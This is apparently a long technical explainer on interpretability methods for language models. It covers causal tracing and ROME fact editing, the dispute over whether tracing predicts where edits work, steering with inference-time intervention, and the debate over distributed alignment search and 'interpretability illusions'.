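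The method explains attention scores better than it explains the final attention pattern, which also depends on the scores at other positions. Error terms remain a problem. On a multiple-choice question, the researchers found that heads attended to the option carrying a "correct answer" feature, but error terms hid much of how the model computed that feature.

A 2026 method maps possible connections without running any prompts. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, compares the directions in which one component writes with those that another reads:

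$$C = \frac{\lVert RW \rVert_F}{\lVert R \rVert_F\, \lVert W \rVert_F}$$

$W$ is the writer's output matrix, $R$ is the reader's input matrix, and the bars denote a matrix's overall size. $C$ runs from 0 to 1, and the average of $C^2$ is $1/d$ for randomly oriented components in a residual stream of $d$ numbers. Mapping all 630 million pairs in GPT-2 small takes 15 seconds. One group of strongly connected heads contained all the induction heads in the study and two of the three name movers. Disabling this group removed 94.7% of the model's ability to copy from context.

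The map shows which components could communicate, but not what they send on a given prompt. Using it to choose connections for path patching takes little compute, but it can't identify a signal's origin by itself.

None of these methods comes close to completely explaining a large model. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to fully understand how networks work. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that the team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because investigations of misbehaving models need it. Google DeepMind's team had already moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

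Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* proposes, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most neurons in very large models directly. If so, they could trace signals through the network's own neurons, without a substitute model or error terms.

### When to call a part the origin

Since researchers rarely have the whole graph, they need a rule for when to stop tracing. The rule has to start with a specific piece of content and a pair of prompts that differ in it. Working back from the output, a researcher can call a component the origin of that content if all of these hold:

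1. Restoring only its output, while its inputs stay corrupted, restores most of the signal in later components.
2. Giving it clean inputs while holding its output at the corrupted value does not restore the signal.
3. Later components can use the content in its output, but the content is not yet usable in any of its inputs, including the positions it attends to.
4. Changing the ingredients in its inputs changes its output in the way that the proposed computation predicts.

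If a component's input already contains the content, the researcher next examines the component that wrote it. If several components each supply part of the signal, the rule applies to them as a group. If the trace reaches an error term or an unexplained attention pattern, the researcher can conclude only that the content arises there or earlier.

The position signal in the indirect-object circuit comes close to meeting the rule. Replacing the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads, without changing their inputs, redirected most of the signal. But Wang and colleagues did not work out how the induction heads turn a match into a position, and these heads are in the middle of the model, where earlier components could have done part of the computation. The case is stronger for one of the duplicate token heads, which is in the first layer. Its only inputs are the word and position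 vectors, so no earlier component could have found the repeated name.

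## Where does a language model keep its facts?

In 2022 researchers reported finding which of a model's weights hold facts such as the Eiffel Tower's location, and others have disputed their account since. The evidence now favours the view that facts are stored across several early and middle layers, which act on the last token of the subject ("Tower"). It counts against the idea that each fact sits in a single layer that researchers can locate by patching and then edit.

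### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, studied 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, could complete correctly. They used a denoising method called causal tracing. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", they added Gaussian noise, with three times the standard deviation of ordinary token vectors, to the starting vectors of the subject's tokens. They then restored clean activations one place at a time and measured how much the probability of "Seattle" rose.

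The correct answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the normal run and 8.5% in the noisy run, so restoring activations could recover about 18.6 percentage points.

| What the researchers restored | Token | Points recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after layer 15 | Last token of the subject | 8.7 |
| MLP outputs, ten layers around layer 17 | Last token of the subject | 6.6 |
| Attention outputs, ten layers | Last token of the subject | 1.6 |
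| Attention outputs, ten layers around layer 32 | Last token of the prompt | 8.0 |

Restoring a single MLP or attention layer usually did almost nothing, which is why they restored ten at a time.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" identified two regions with strong effects. The late site is at the last token of the prompt in the upper layers, where every transformer must have a strong effect. The early site is at the last token of the subject in the middle layers. A transformer's design does not guarantee a peak there, and MLP layers accounted for most of the effect at this site.

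The pattern has exceptions. The decisive token was "Mitsubishi" when the model recalled where Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters, and "Madame" when it recalled where Madame de Montesson died. Zhang and Nanda also found a much weaker early peak when they swapped words instead of adding noise.

### Cutting off the MLP layers

Restoring the residual stream at the early site shows that the stream there carries something the answer depends on. To test whether the MLP layers produce it, Meng and colleagues again restored the clean stream at the subject's last token after one layer, but held the later MLP outputs at that token at their values from the noisy run.

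Holding the MLP outputs fixed eliminated the effect of restoring the stream at a low layer, but made little difference when the stream was restored at a higher layer. Holding the attention outputs fixed instead produced no such contrast.

If the clean stream at a low layer had already contained "Seattle" in usable form, attention heads could have carried it to the last token without later MLP layers. The middle MLP layers must therefore add something that the answer depends on. This is better evidence about storage than restoration alone, which doesn't show whether information originates at a site or only passes through it.

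The MLP layers might add the city or only complete an earlier step, such as recognising "Space Needle" as the name of a building. The held outputs also come from a noisy run, so some of the damage could be spoofing.

Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLP layers take in a representation of the subject and output facts about it. In their account, these outputs add up in the residual stream, and attention heads in higher layers then copy the sum to the last token. They conjectured that any one of those MLP layers could store any fact.

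### The rank-one edit

To test that conjecture, Meng and colleagues tried to write new facts into the weights of a single MLP layer. An MLP layer has two weight matrices. The first, followed by a nonlinear function, turns the residual stream into neuron activations, and the second, $W$, turns those activations into the layer's output. They treated $W$ as a memory that maps keys to values. The key $k$ is the pattern of neuron activations for a subject, and the value $Wk$ is what the layer adds to the residual stream.

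Their method is called ROME, for rank-one model editing. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, it takes three steps:

1. Find the key $k_*$ by averaging the neuron activations at the subject's last token over a set of short random texts that end in "Space Needle".
2. Find a value $v_*$ by gradient descent. The search looks for a layer output that makes the model answer "Paris" without changing much about how it completes "Space Needle is a".
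3. Change $W$ so that $k_*$ now produces $v_*$:

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

The matrix $C$ describes which neurons tend to be active together in ordinary text. For any other key $k$, the layer's output changes by

$$(v_* - Wk_*)\;\frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

The fraction is 1 when $k$ equals $k_*$, so the edited subject gets exactly the new value. It is close to 0 for keys that have little in common with $k_*$, so the edit should leave most other facts unchanged. The edit is called "rank-one" because every change in output is a multiple of the same vector, $v_* - Wk_*$.

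Meng and colleagues tested ROME by inserting false facts into GPT-2 XL. After an edit, the model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one on practically all of the edited prompts and on 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects that the edit should have left alone, the true answer was more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Edits worked best at the subject's last token and generalized best to paraphrases around layer 18, close to the peak in causal tracing. The researchers took this agreement as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

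The weak point in that argument is the search for $v_*$. It looks for any output that will make the model produce "Paris", regardless of what the layer held before. A successful edit shows that the layer can hold the new fact, but the old one might have been stored elsewhere.

### Following the subject to the last token

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) asked how information about the subject reaches the end of the prompt. Only attention can move it there, so they blocked attention from the last token to chosen earlier tokens. They did this by setting the scores for those tokens to minus infinity in each affected head, which makes the attention weights zero. They blocked attention in nine adjacent layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five at a time in GPT-J, which has 28 layers.

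Blocking the last token's attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the remaining words, which specify the kind of fact to recall, cut the probability by 35% to 45% at lower layers. For a prompt like "Beats Music is owned by", the last token therefore seems to receive information about ownership before information about Beats Music. Causal tracing couldn't have shown this order, because it tests which places can restore the answer, not when information moves between them. Blocking attention can also miss some transfers, because information might have moved before the blocked layers.

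To see what information the subject's last token held by that point, they then applied the logit lens to it and counted how many of the top 50 words appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. In the upper layers, the share was nearly half. For "Iron Man", the list included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". Setting ten early MLP layers to zero at that token reduced the share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention layers reduced it by less than 30%. This supports Meng and colleagues' view that MLP layers supply information about the subject, but it indicates that much of this happens in lower layers.

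Geva and colleagues also found that attention does more than copy. For 68.2% of the prompts, the output of at least one attention layer at the last token decoded to the correct answer. Yet in the subject's vector, the same answer ranked about 1,000th on average among roughly 50,000 tokens. In about 30% of these cases in GPT-2 XL, a head's weights alone linked a token of the subject's name to the answer, so attention weights may store part of some facts. The rank is weaker evidence, because the subject's vector may have held the answer in a form that the lens decodes poorly.

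### Does tracing predict where edits work?

If a fact is stored where causal tracing locates it, editing the model there should work better than editing it elsewhere. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this prediction separately for each fact, whereas Meng and colleagues had compared averages over many facts.

They took 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For each, they measured how much of the lost probability came back when they restored five adjacent MLP layers, and took the highest score over all tokens. Separately, they used ROME to write a false answer into each of nine layers. They scored an edit by how far it raised the probability of the false answer, as a fraction of the largest possible rise:

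$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

ROME normally edits layer 6 of GPT-J, a choice based on average tracing results. At that layer, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and its rewrite score was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Many facts had their strongest tracing effects well outside the layers that editors usually change, for instance in layers 16 to 20, but edits to the usual layers still worked on them.

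The researchers then fitted regressions to see what predicted the rewrite score. $R^2$ is the share of the variation that a regression explains.

| Predictors | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Edit layer | 0.947 |
| Tracing effect | 0.016 |
| Both | 0.948 |

Once one knows which layer was edited, the tracing effect explains only another 0.1% of the variation.

Edit layer's 0.947 presumably reflects mostly the failure of edits at the last layer, since average rewrite scores were above 96% at every other tested layer. That failure has little to do with storage, because no attention heads remain after the last layer to carry anything from the subject to the end of the prompt. The high scores at the other layers also leave little variation for the tracing effect to predict. But Hase and colleagues got similar results when they scored edits on paraphrases and on similar subjects, used GPT-2 XL or a different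 set of facts, and took the tracing effect at the subject's last token only.

### Four other editing tasks

Writing in a false answer differs from causal tracing in several ways, and one of them might have hidden a real connection. Hase and colleagues therefore designed four other tasks. The table uses their example, "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in".

| Task | Input | Aim of the edit |
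|---|---|---|
| Error Injection (the original task) | Ordinary prompt | Raise the probability of "Sweden" |
| Tracing Reversal | Ordinary prompt | Raise the answer the model gives when the subject is noisy |
| Fact Erasure | Ordinary prompt | Lower the probability of "Spain" |
| Fact Amplification | Ordinary prompt | Raise the probability of "Spain" further |
| Fact Forcing | Prompt with noise on the subject | Raise the probability of "Spain" |

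Fact Forcing has no practical use, but it is almost the same problem as causal tracing. In both, the goal is to recover the true answer from a noisy subject.

They tried each task with ROME, with a related method that spreads its change over several layers, and with ordinary fine-tuning of one or five layers. In every combination, adding the tracing effect raised $R^2$ by 0.032 or less. The clearest gain came from Fact Forcing with fine-tuning, where tracing explained about 3% more of the variation. This gain was statistically significant, and comparing the tasks suggests that it came from the noisy input. Even there, always editing an early or middle MLP layer would have worked better than using the tracing results to choose a layer.

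Tracing didn't help with erasing a fact, which is surprising because we would expect knowing where a fact is to make it easier to erase.

### Where a fact travels and where to change it

Hase and colleagues conclude that finding where a model's representations carry factual information during a run, as causal tracing does, is different from finding where a change to the weights will best alter the answer, as editing requires. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override what earlier or later layers contribute, and summarise this hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." One difficulty they point out is that swapping a transformer's layers badly damages its performance, so it should matter where information enters the residual stream.

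They still see value in causal tracing. It picked out the subject's last token, and ROME does work better on average there than at other tokens. This was a success because the end of the prompt might have seemed a more natural place to intervene. But they note that the evidence about tokens also comes from averages, and that a fact-by-fact comparison would be stronger.

The average and fact-by-fact results are compatible. Across a whole dataset, tracing effects can be strongest, and editing can work best, in early and middle layers, even if a fact with an unusually late tracing peak is no easier to edit in late layers. The average result supports a claim about which region usually matters, but it doesn't justify assigning a particular fact to a particular layer.

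Hase and colleagues' result also doesn't show that the traced layers lack the facts. If an edit can override a fact from almost any layer, its success at one layer is poor evidence for or against the fact having been stored there. Meng and colleagues therefore mainly lose the support they drew from ROME. The result doesn't affect their experiment with held MLP outputs or Geva and colleagues' finding about early MLP layers.

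### The early site in newer models

Most of this work used GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which are small and old by current standards. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) repeated the tracing on Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, and two masked diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream. The diffusion models start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, and every token can attend to the whole text. All four models had an early site at the subject's last token, with MLP layers contributing most of the effect. This early effect was weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models.

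In both diffusion models, edits also worked best at the subject's last token. The best layers for editing only partly overlapped with the traced layers, so Park and Jo chose their edit layers by testing them. Causal tracing therefore finds the right token in these models too, although they process and generate text quite differently.

In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) studied 17 models. In GPT and Llama models, restoring early MLP layers generally had the largest effect. In Qwen models and DeepSeek models derived from them, restoring early attention layers also had a large effect, and the researchers concluded that these models store many of their facts in attention.

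Choe and colleagues' other experiments don't all agree. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, they held the most important layer of each type at its corrupted output and measured how much this reduced the effect of restoring the stream. Holding the attention layer reduced it by 8%, and holding the MLP layer reduced it by 84%. They suggest that information can bypass a blocked attention layer. To block attention more thoroughly, they set the outputs of five adjacent layers to zero, and found that early attention did matter in Qwen.

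These results would also occur if early attention only gathered the subject's name. At the last token of "Eiffel Tower", the model can't identify the landmark until an attention head has brought over "Eiffel". Restoring that head's output would therefore have a large effect, and removing it would ruin recall, even if MLP layers held every fact. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to check whether the attention output contains the answer or only the name. Park and Jo also saw some early attention effect in Qwen2.5 7B, but found that the MLP layers contributed more.

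### One layer or many?

Other recent studies question whether a single layer is the right place to look for a fact. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) describes a tool for exploring where models hold facts. In its example, causal tracing placed "Paris" at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", at layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and at layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". This is a small test, with one fact and three wordings, and a small change can move the highest point of a broad peak a long way. But someone who tried only one of these prompts could easily have reported a precise layer too confidently.

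The best layer to edit hardly depends on the fact. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, compared editing every fact at its own best layer with editing all of them at one fixed layer, in GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 3 12B. The fixed layer usually did nearly as well. Its two poorest results came on a set of biographical facts, where it scored 0.83 in GPT-2 XL and 0.85 in Gemma, against 0.89 and 0.93 for the individually chosen layers. Layers chosen by causal tracing scored 0.69 and 0.68. If one layer suits almost every fact, then successful edits there tell us something about how the model responds to edits but give very little evidence of where any particular fact is stored.

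Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the set of layers that each fact needs. They used 2,000 prompts per model, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which a model should complete with "German". Their search has three stages:

1. Find the earliest layer after which the vectors for "Angela Merkel" need no further processing. To test a layer, the researchers copy its output at those tokens into all later layers and check that the model still answers "German".
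2. Look for layers before that point which the model can do without. The researchers pass the vectors for "Angela Merkel" directly from one chosen layer to the next, and give the skipped layers vectors from a prompt about Bill Gates. They skip as many layers as they can at each step while the answer stays "German".
3. Repeat the search without the limit from the first stage, to see whether deeper layers can do the same job.

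| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Average layer after which the subject needs no more processing | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Average steps in the path, counting the starting vectors | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with a different second path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average layer where the second path ends | 13.9 | 18.1 |

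Most facts needed several layers, and most had a second, deeper path that also led to the right answer. Hochman and colleagues suggest this explains the mismatch between tracing and editing. If recall requires several steps, an edit can succeed by changing any of them, including one that doesn't hold the fact.

They also conclude that models store each fact across several layers, but the experiment doesn't show this. They acknowledge that a layer on the path may retrieve part of the answer, prepare the subject for a later retrieval, or convert the result into a form that other layers can use. Only the first of these would mean that the layer stores part of the fact, so a fact stored entirely in one layer could still need a path of six layers.

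The deeper paths are also harder to interpret. When Hochman and colleagues gave the skipped layers earlier vectors for Angela Merkel instead of vectors for Bill Gates, the second path stayed about as long but ended around layer 18 in Llama and 21 in Qwen, so its depth depends partly on the intervention. The researchers can't tell whether the models use these deeper layers to process the subject in ordinary runs, or whether training merely left them able to do so.

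## Does steering a behaviour from one place show that it comes from there?

Researchers have used steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations, to make models more truthful, to switch refusals on and off, and to shift an assistant's personality. When it works, they often take it as evidence of where the behaviour is located. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, set out the usual steps:

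1. Pick a place that might be responsible for a behaviour, for example by probing.
2. Run the model on a set of inputs and record the activations there.
3. Edit those activations and let the model produce new outputs.
4. If the behaviour changes as expected, count this as evidence that it is located there.

A successful edit shows that later parts of the model respond to a change at that place, but not that the model uses the place for that behaviour without the edit.

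### Steering a model towards the truth

Wang and Veitch tested the argument on inference-time intervention, a steering method from Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*. It uses TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Li and colleagues gave the model LLaMA-7B these questions with true or false answers attached, and trained a probe on each attention head's output to tell the two apart. The best probe was right 83.3% of the time, against 50% for guessing. They then took the heads with the most accurate probes and shifted their outputs at every token of the model's answers:

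$$o_h' = o_h + \alpha\,\sigma_h\,\theta_h$$

Here $o_h$ is the output of head $h$, and $\theta_h$ is its "truthful" direction, for instance the average activation on true answers minus the average on false ones. $\sigma_h$ is how much activations normally vary along that direction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the shift. In Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, the method raised truthfulness from 32.5% to 65.1%. Li and colleagues did not claim to understand what the shift does inside the model.

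Wang and Veitch repeated this with Alpaca-7B, shifting the 16 of its 1,024 heads that had the best probes. For comparison, they made 16 random draws of 16 heads each and computed vectors for them in the same way. They scored truthfulness multiplied by informativeness, because a model can avoid all falsehoods by replying "I have no comment" to everything. Steering the random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness, and the probe-chosen heads scored much higher than the random ones ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$), which looked like good evidence that the 16 probe-chosen heads were special.

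### Giving every place its best edit

The comparison was flawed because the method uses the same activations to choose heads and to compute their steering vectors. If a head's probe is inaccurate, the direction estimated for that head may be mostly noise, so steering there could fail even if a better vector would have worked.

To rule this out, Wang and Veitch trained the edits. They paired truthful with untruthful answers to the same questions, and used a fine-tuning method that makes the truthful answer more probable relative to the other. In each layer, the trained edit adds the following to the residual stream:

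$$\langle a, o\rangle \sum_h W_h b_h$$

$W_h$ is the matrix through which head $h$ writes to the stream, and $b_h$ is a trained vector for that head. The inner product $\langle a, o\rangle$ sets the edit's strength for the current input, where $a$ is a trained vector and $o$ contains the outputs of all the heads in the layer. Setting $b_h$ to zero for all but the chosen heads makes the edit write only through those heads.

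| Where the edit writes | Original steering | Trained edit |
|---|---|---|
| 16 heads with the best probes | Clearly better than random heads | About as good as training all heads |
| 16 random heads | Often no noticeable effect | Often as good as the probe-chosen heads |
| One random head (24 tried) | Not tested | 5 of the 24 about as good as training all heads |

The random sets of 16 were the same ones that had done badly under the original method. None of the five successful single heads had high probe accuracy. If the 24 heads are representative, about 200 of the model's 1,024 heads would work, although such a small sample leaves a wide margin of error.

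Training the edits changes the conclusion because the first comparison measured how well one method of making vectors works at each place. A fair comparison needs the best edit that each place allows. Steering works at so many heads probably because they all add to the same residual stream, so a suitable vector at many of them can affect whatever later layers use to choose an answer.

Training the edit also makes successful steering weaker evidence of where the behaviour comes from. The edit learns what truthful answers look like from thousands of labelled pairs, so the behaviour may come partly from the training data. And although a single-head edit writes through one head, its strength can depend on all 32 heads in that layer.

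Wang and Veitch conclude that successful edits by themselves can't provide evidence for localization. They see no useful sense in which a behaviour is located at a place if editing that place works no better than editing a random one. This seems right for claims that rest on steering alone. But a few heads could still compute whether a statement is true in the unedited model, even if training can make hundreds of others produce the same effect. The probe-chosen heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice scores, which are based on the probabilities of fixed answers rather than on the text the model writes. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads may be special for what the model "knows", but caution that this isn't rigorous evidence either.

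Someone who monitors only 16 attention heads to detect untruthful answers could miss changes made through other heads.

### Searching for a direction

An edit can also work through a route that the network doesn't use in ordinary runs. The best-studied example involves distributed alignment search (DAS), a method that Atticus Geiger and others developed to find where a network represents a variable. An MLP layer or a residual stream usually carries several pieces of information at once, so DAS looks for a direction, or a small set of directions, within its activations. With a single direction, the method has four steps:

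1. Choose a place and a variable, such as which of two names comes first in a sentence.
2. Take two prompts that differ in this variable, with activations $s$ (source) and $t$ (target). Replace only the part of $t$ that lies along a vector $v$ of length 1:
$$t' = t + (v\cdot s - v\cdot t)\,v$$
3. Keep the network's weights fixed and adjust $v$ by gradient descent until the output changes as if the variable had changed.
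4. Test $v$ on new prompts. Interchange accuracy is the share of predictions that change as expected.

The search is guided only by the output, so it can select any direction that produces the right answer. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how this can mislead. Patching along $v$ can work only if the two prompts' activations differ along $v$ and changes along $v$ affect the output. Activations differ along a disconnected direction, but changes along it have no effect on the output. Changes along a dormant direction can affect the output, but activations have the same value along it on both prompts. Adding the two directions gives one that meets both conditions.

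Suppose a component's activation consists of two numbers, $(u, w)$. The activation is (4, 0) for the Eiffel Tower prompt and (−4, 0) for the Colosseum prompt. No other part of the network uses $u$. The component adds $2w$ to the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome", but $w$ is always 0, so it normally adds nothing. Other parts of the network produce the answer, with a logit difference of 4 for the Eiffel Tower and −4 for the Colosseum.

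Patching from the Eiffel prompt into the Colosseum prompt along $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ adds $(8/\sqrt{2})\,v = (4, 4)$, because the source has a value of $4/\sqrt{2}$ along $v$ and the target has $-4/\sqrt{2}$.

| Patched into the Colosseum run | $u$ | $w$ | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| $u$ alone | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| $w$ alone | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| The whole component | 4 | 0 | −4 |
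| The direction $v$ | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The patch along $v$ restores the whole difference, although patching the entire component has no effect. The patch along $v$ works by turning a difference in $u$ into a value of $w$ that no prompt produces.

MLP layers have plenty of room for this. In GPT-2 small, each one has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity, three quarters of the total, have no effect on the layer's output.

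### The test on the indirect-object task

Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit. The S-inhibition heads send the position signal that the name movers use. The MLP in layer 8 lies between them but contributes little to the task.

They used DAS to find one direction in that MLP's neurons and another in the residual stream after layer 8, both at the last token. They then patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the first two names, aiming to make the model predict the wrong name. The third column gives the percentage fall in the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one. At 100%, the two names have equal logits on average, and above 100% the wrong name has the higher average logit.

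| Place | What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP in layer 8 | Everything | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP in layer 8 | The direction DAS found | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP in layer 8 | The same, minus the part that can't affect the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream | Everything | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream | The direction DAS found | 140.7% | 74.8% |
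| Residual stream | The same, minus the part that the name movers can't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP direction behaves like the numerical example. Patching it had a sizeable effect, which mostly disappeared when the researchers removed the disconnected part or patched the whole layer. They found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so such a direction doesn't depend on anything this layer has learned.

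The residual-stream direction passed the same checks, and the heads known to send the position signal write to it. Everything that earlier layers computed at the last token passes through the stream at this point, so an earlier component can't bypass the patch. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend searching in the residual stream, and checking any result by more than its effect on the output.

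Similar directions have been found for factual recall in GPT-2 XL, and they may explain why fact edits succeed even in layers that don't seem to store the fact.

### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label "illusion". They regard these effects as facts about how the network represents information, and think a good method should be able to discover them.

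Their main argument is that removing the disconnected part can also make a correct direction look illusory. They use a toy network from the original paper, which turns an input $x$ into three hidden values $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs twice the second value plus the third. The third value clearly carries the signal. Patching it from a run with $x = 5$ into a run with $x = 1$ changes the output from 1 to 5. But part of the third value's direction, $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, has no effect on the output. Patching along what remains, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, which is 20% of the original change.

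The result is 20% only if the remaining vector is left shorter than length 1. Patching along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1, which gives the full output of 5. But the supposedly illusory direction in this network, $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, then passes too, because its remaining part points the same way. Neither version of the test separates the two directions here, so Wu and colleagues are right that the test can't settle the matter by itself.

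They also object to the evidence from real models:

- An interchange accuracy of 4.2% looks to them like a failure to find anything, since their own studies regularly get much higher values, in one case around 85%.
- A fall in logit difference can look large when behaviour hasn't changed. If the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the fall is about 50%.
- The factual experiments fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, and such a direction would probably not work for other facts.

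Makelov and colleagues had already defended their metric, arguing that several components usually share a signal, so a component that removes half the logit difference is important even if it can't change the answer on its own. That is a fair point about the size of the effect, but the objection to fitting a single pair of facts seems sound.

When Wu and colleagues ran DAS on the name task themselves, interchange accuracy was 70% for the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% for the MLP. Within layer 8, accuracy rose from about 11% at the input to 48% at the attention output and 69% at the layer's output. This agrees with the known circuit, in which attention heads supply the position signal, so DAS can identify the right location when used this way.

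The two sides agree on most of the measurements and agree that such directions will be common, but they disagree about how to describe these directions. In the numerical example, $2w$ equals $(u + w) - (u - w)$, so one could say that the component carries two active signals that cancel, and that the patch changes only one of them. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible but think it unlikely for real MLPs, because it would require strong signals to cancel almost exactly in many layers, and because random weights give the same result. They also assume that attention heads and MLP layers are meaningful units. If one could freely mix activations from different components, it would be hard to distinguish the real direction from the illusory one.

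The dispute is partly about the word "illusion", which the conference version of the original paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) kept. Geiger helped write both that version and the reply. The random-weight result is strong evidence against the claim that this MLP produces the answer in ordinary runs.

### Activations that never occur naturally

The successful patch in the numerical example created the activation (0, 4), which no prompt produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, looked at how often interventions do this. They tested three methods: adding the average difference between two groups, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and a version of DAS. All three moved activations away from their natural distribution.

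Even swapping in natural values can produce an unnatural activation. Suppose natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 around zero. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle.

Whether this matters depends on the claim. A change that doesn't affect the next computation doesn't undermine claims about that computation's result. An unusual combination of values doesn't undermine them either if later layers depend only on the sign of one value and that sign stays the same.

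Other changes mislead because they activate a hidden pathway. In one of Grant and colleagues' examples, a small network has three units that each output zero or a positive number, and a positive total means class A. The researchers add the average difference between the classes to each class B input, which should turn it into A.

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first kind | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
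| A, second kind | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, either kind | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first kind, plus the difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second kind, plus the difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits succeed, but the first works only through unit 3, which is inactive for every natural input. Someone who looked only at the total would conclude that the first edit had used the network's normal way of recognising A.

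A hidden pathway can also have effects that the original test doesn't reveal. Grant and colleagues extended the network with a third class, C, and a number representing context. The edited input gives A when that number is below 0.75 but C when it is between 0.75 and 1. No natural input would give C in that higher range, and testing only low values would miss the switch to C.

Their remedy adds a penalty to the DAS search. For each patch, they average natural activations that already have the variable values the patch is meant to create, then penalise the difference between the patched activation and this average. In the numerical example, the direction $v$ would receive a large penalty because the patched activation, (0, 4), is far from the natural Eiffel activation, (4, 0).

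In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought patched activations closer to natural ones without reducing interchange accuracy. On artificial data, a modified version of the penalty reduced the distance between the distributions of patched and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, and the directions it found worked better on classes left out of the search. But keeping activations closer to natural ones doesn't guarantee that an edit avoids hidden pathways. Grant and colleagues also have no general way to tell harmful departures from harmless ones. They advise reporting how far an intervention departs from natural activations and testing it in other contexts.

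### Controls that make the inference stronger

Each control tests a different way in which an edit could succeed without the behaviour coming from that place.

| Control | Alternative explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Edit random places of the same size | Many places can produce the same change |
| Optimize the edit equally hard at every place | The favoured place only received a better edit |
| Patch the whole component as well as the direction | The direction works only when separated from the rest of the component |
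| Repeat the search with random weights in the component | The effect comes from the component's position in the network |
| Use replacement values from natural runs, and check that the resulting activation is natural too | The edit opens a route that the network doesn't normally use |
| Add random vectors of the same length | Any disturbance of that size would do |
| Measure other behaviours and contexts | The edit causes broad changes that happen to include the expected one |
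| Remove the signal as well as adding it | Later parts can respond to the signal but don't normally depend on it |

A sparse autoencoder reproduces activations imperfectly, so replacing an activation with its reconstruction changes it even if the researcher edits no features. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend keeping the original activation and adding only the change due to the edited features, so that the measured effect excludes the reconstruction error. They note that the result can still be an activation the model would never produce.

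Disabling heads is especially useful because it tests what the model relies on when nobody is steering it. All of Wang and Veitch's edits pushed the model towards truthful answers. If disabling the 16 probe-chosen heads reduced truthfulness much more than disabling random heads did, this would be evidence that the model normally depends on them. A finding of no effect would be harder to interpret, because other heads might have compensated.

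## Why can removing a working part change almost nothing?

Disabling a head can leave a model's answer unchanged even if the head helped produce it. In GPT-2 small, three heads called name movers copy "Mary" to the output in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all three with averages, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

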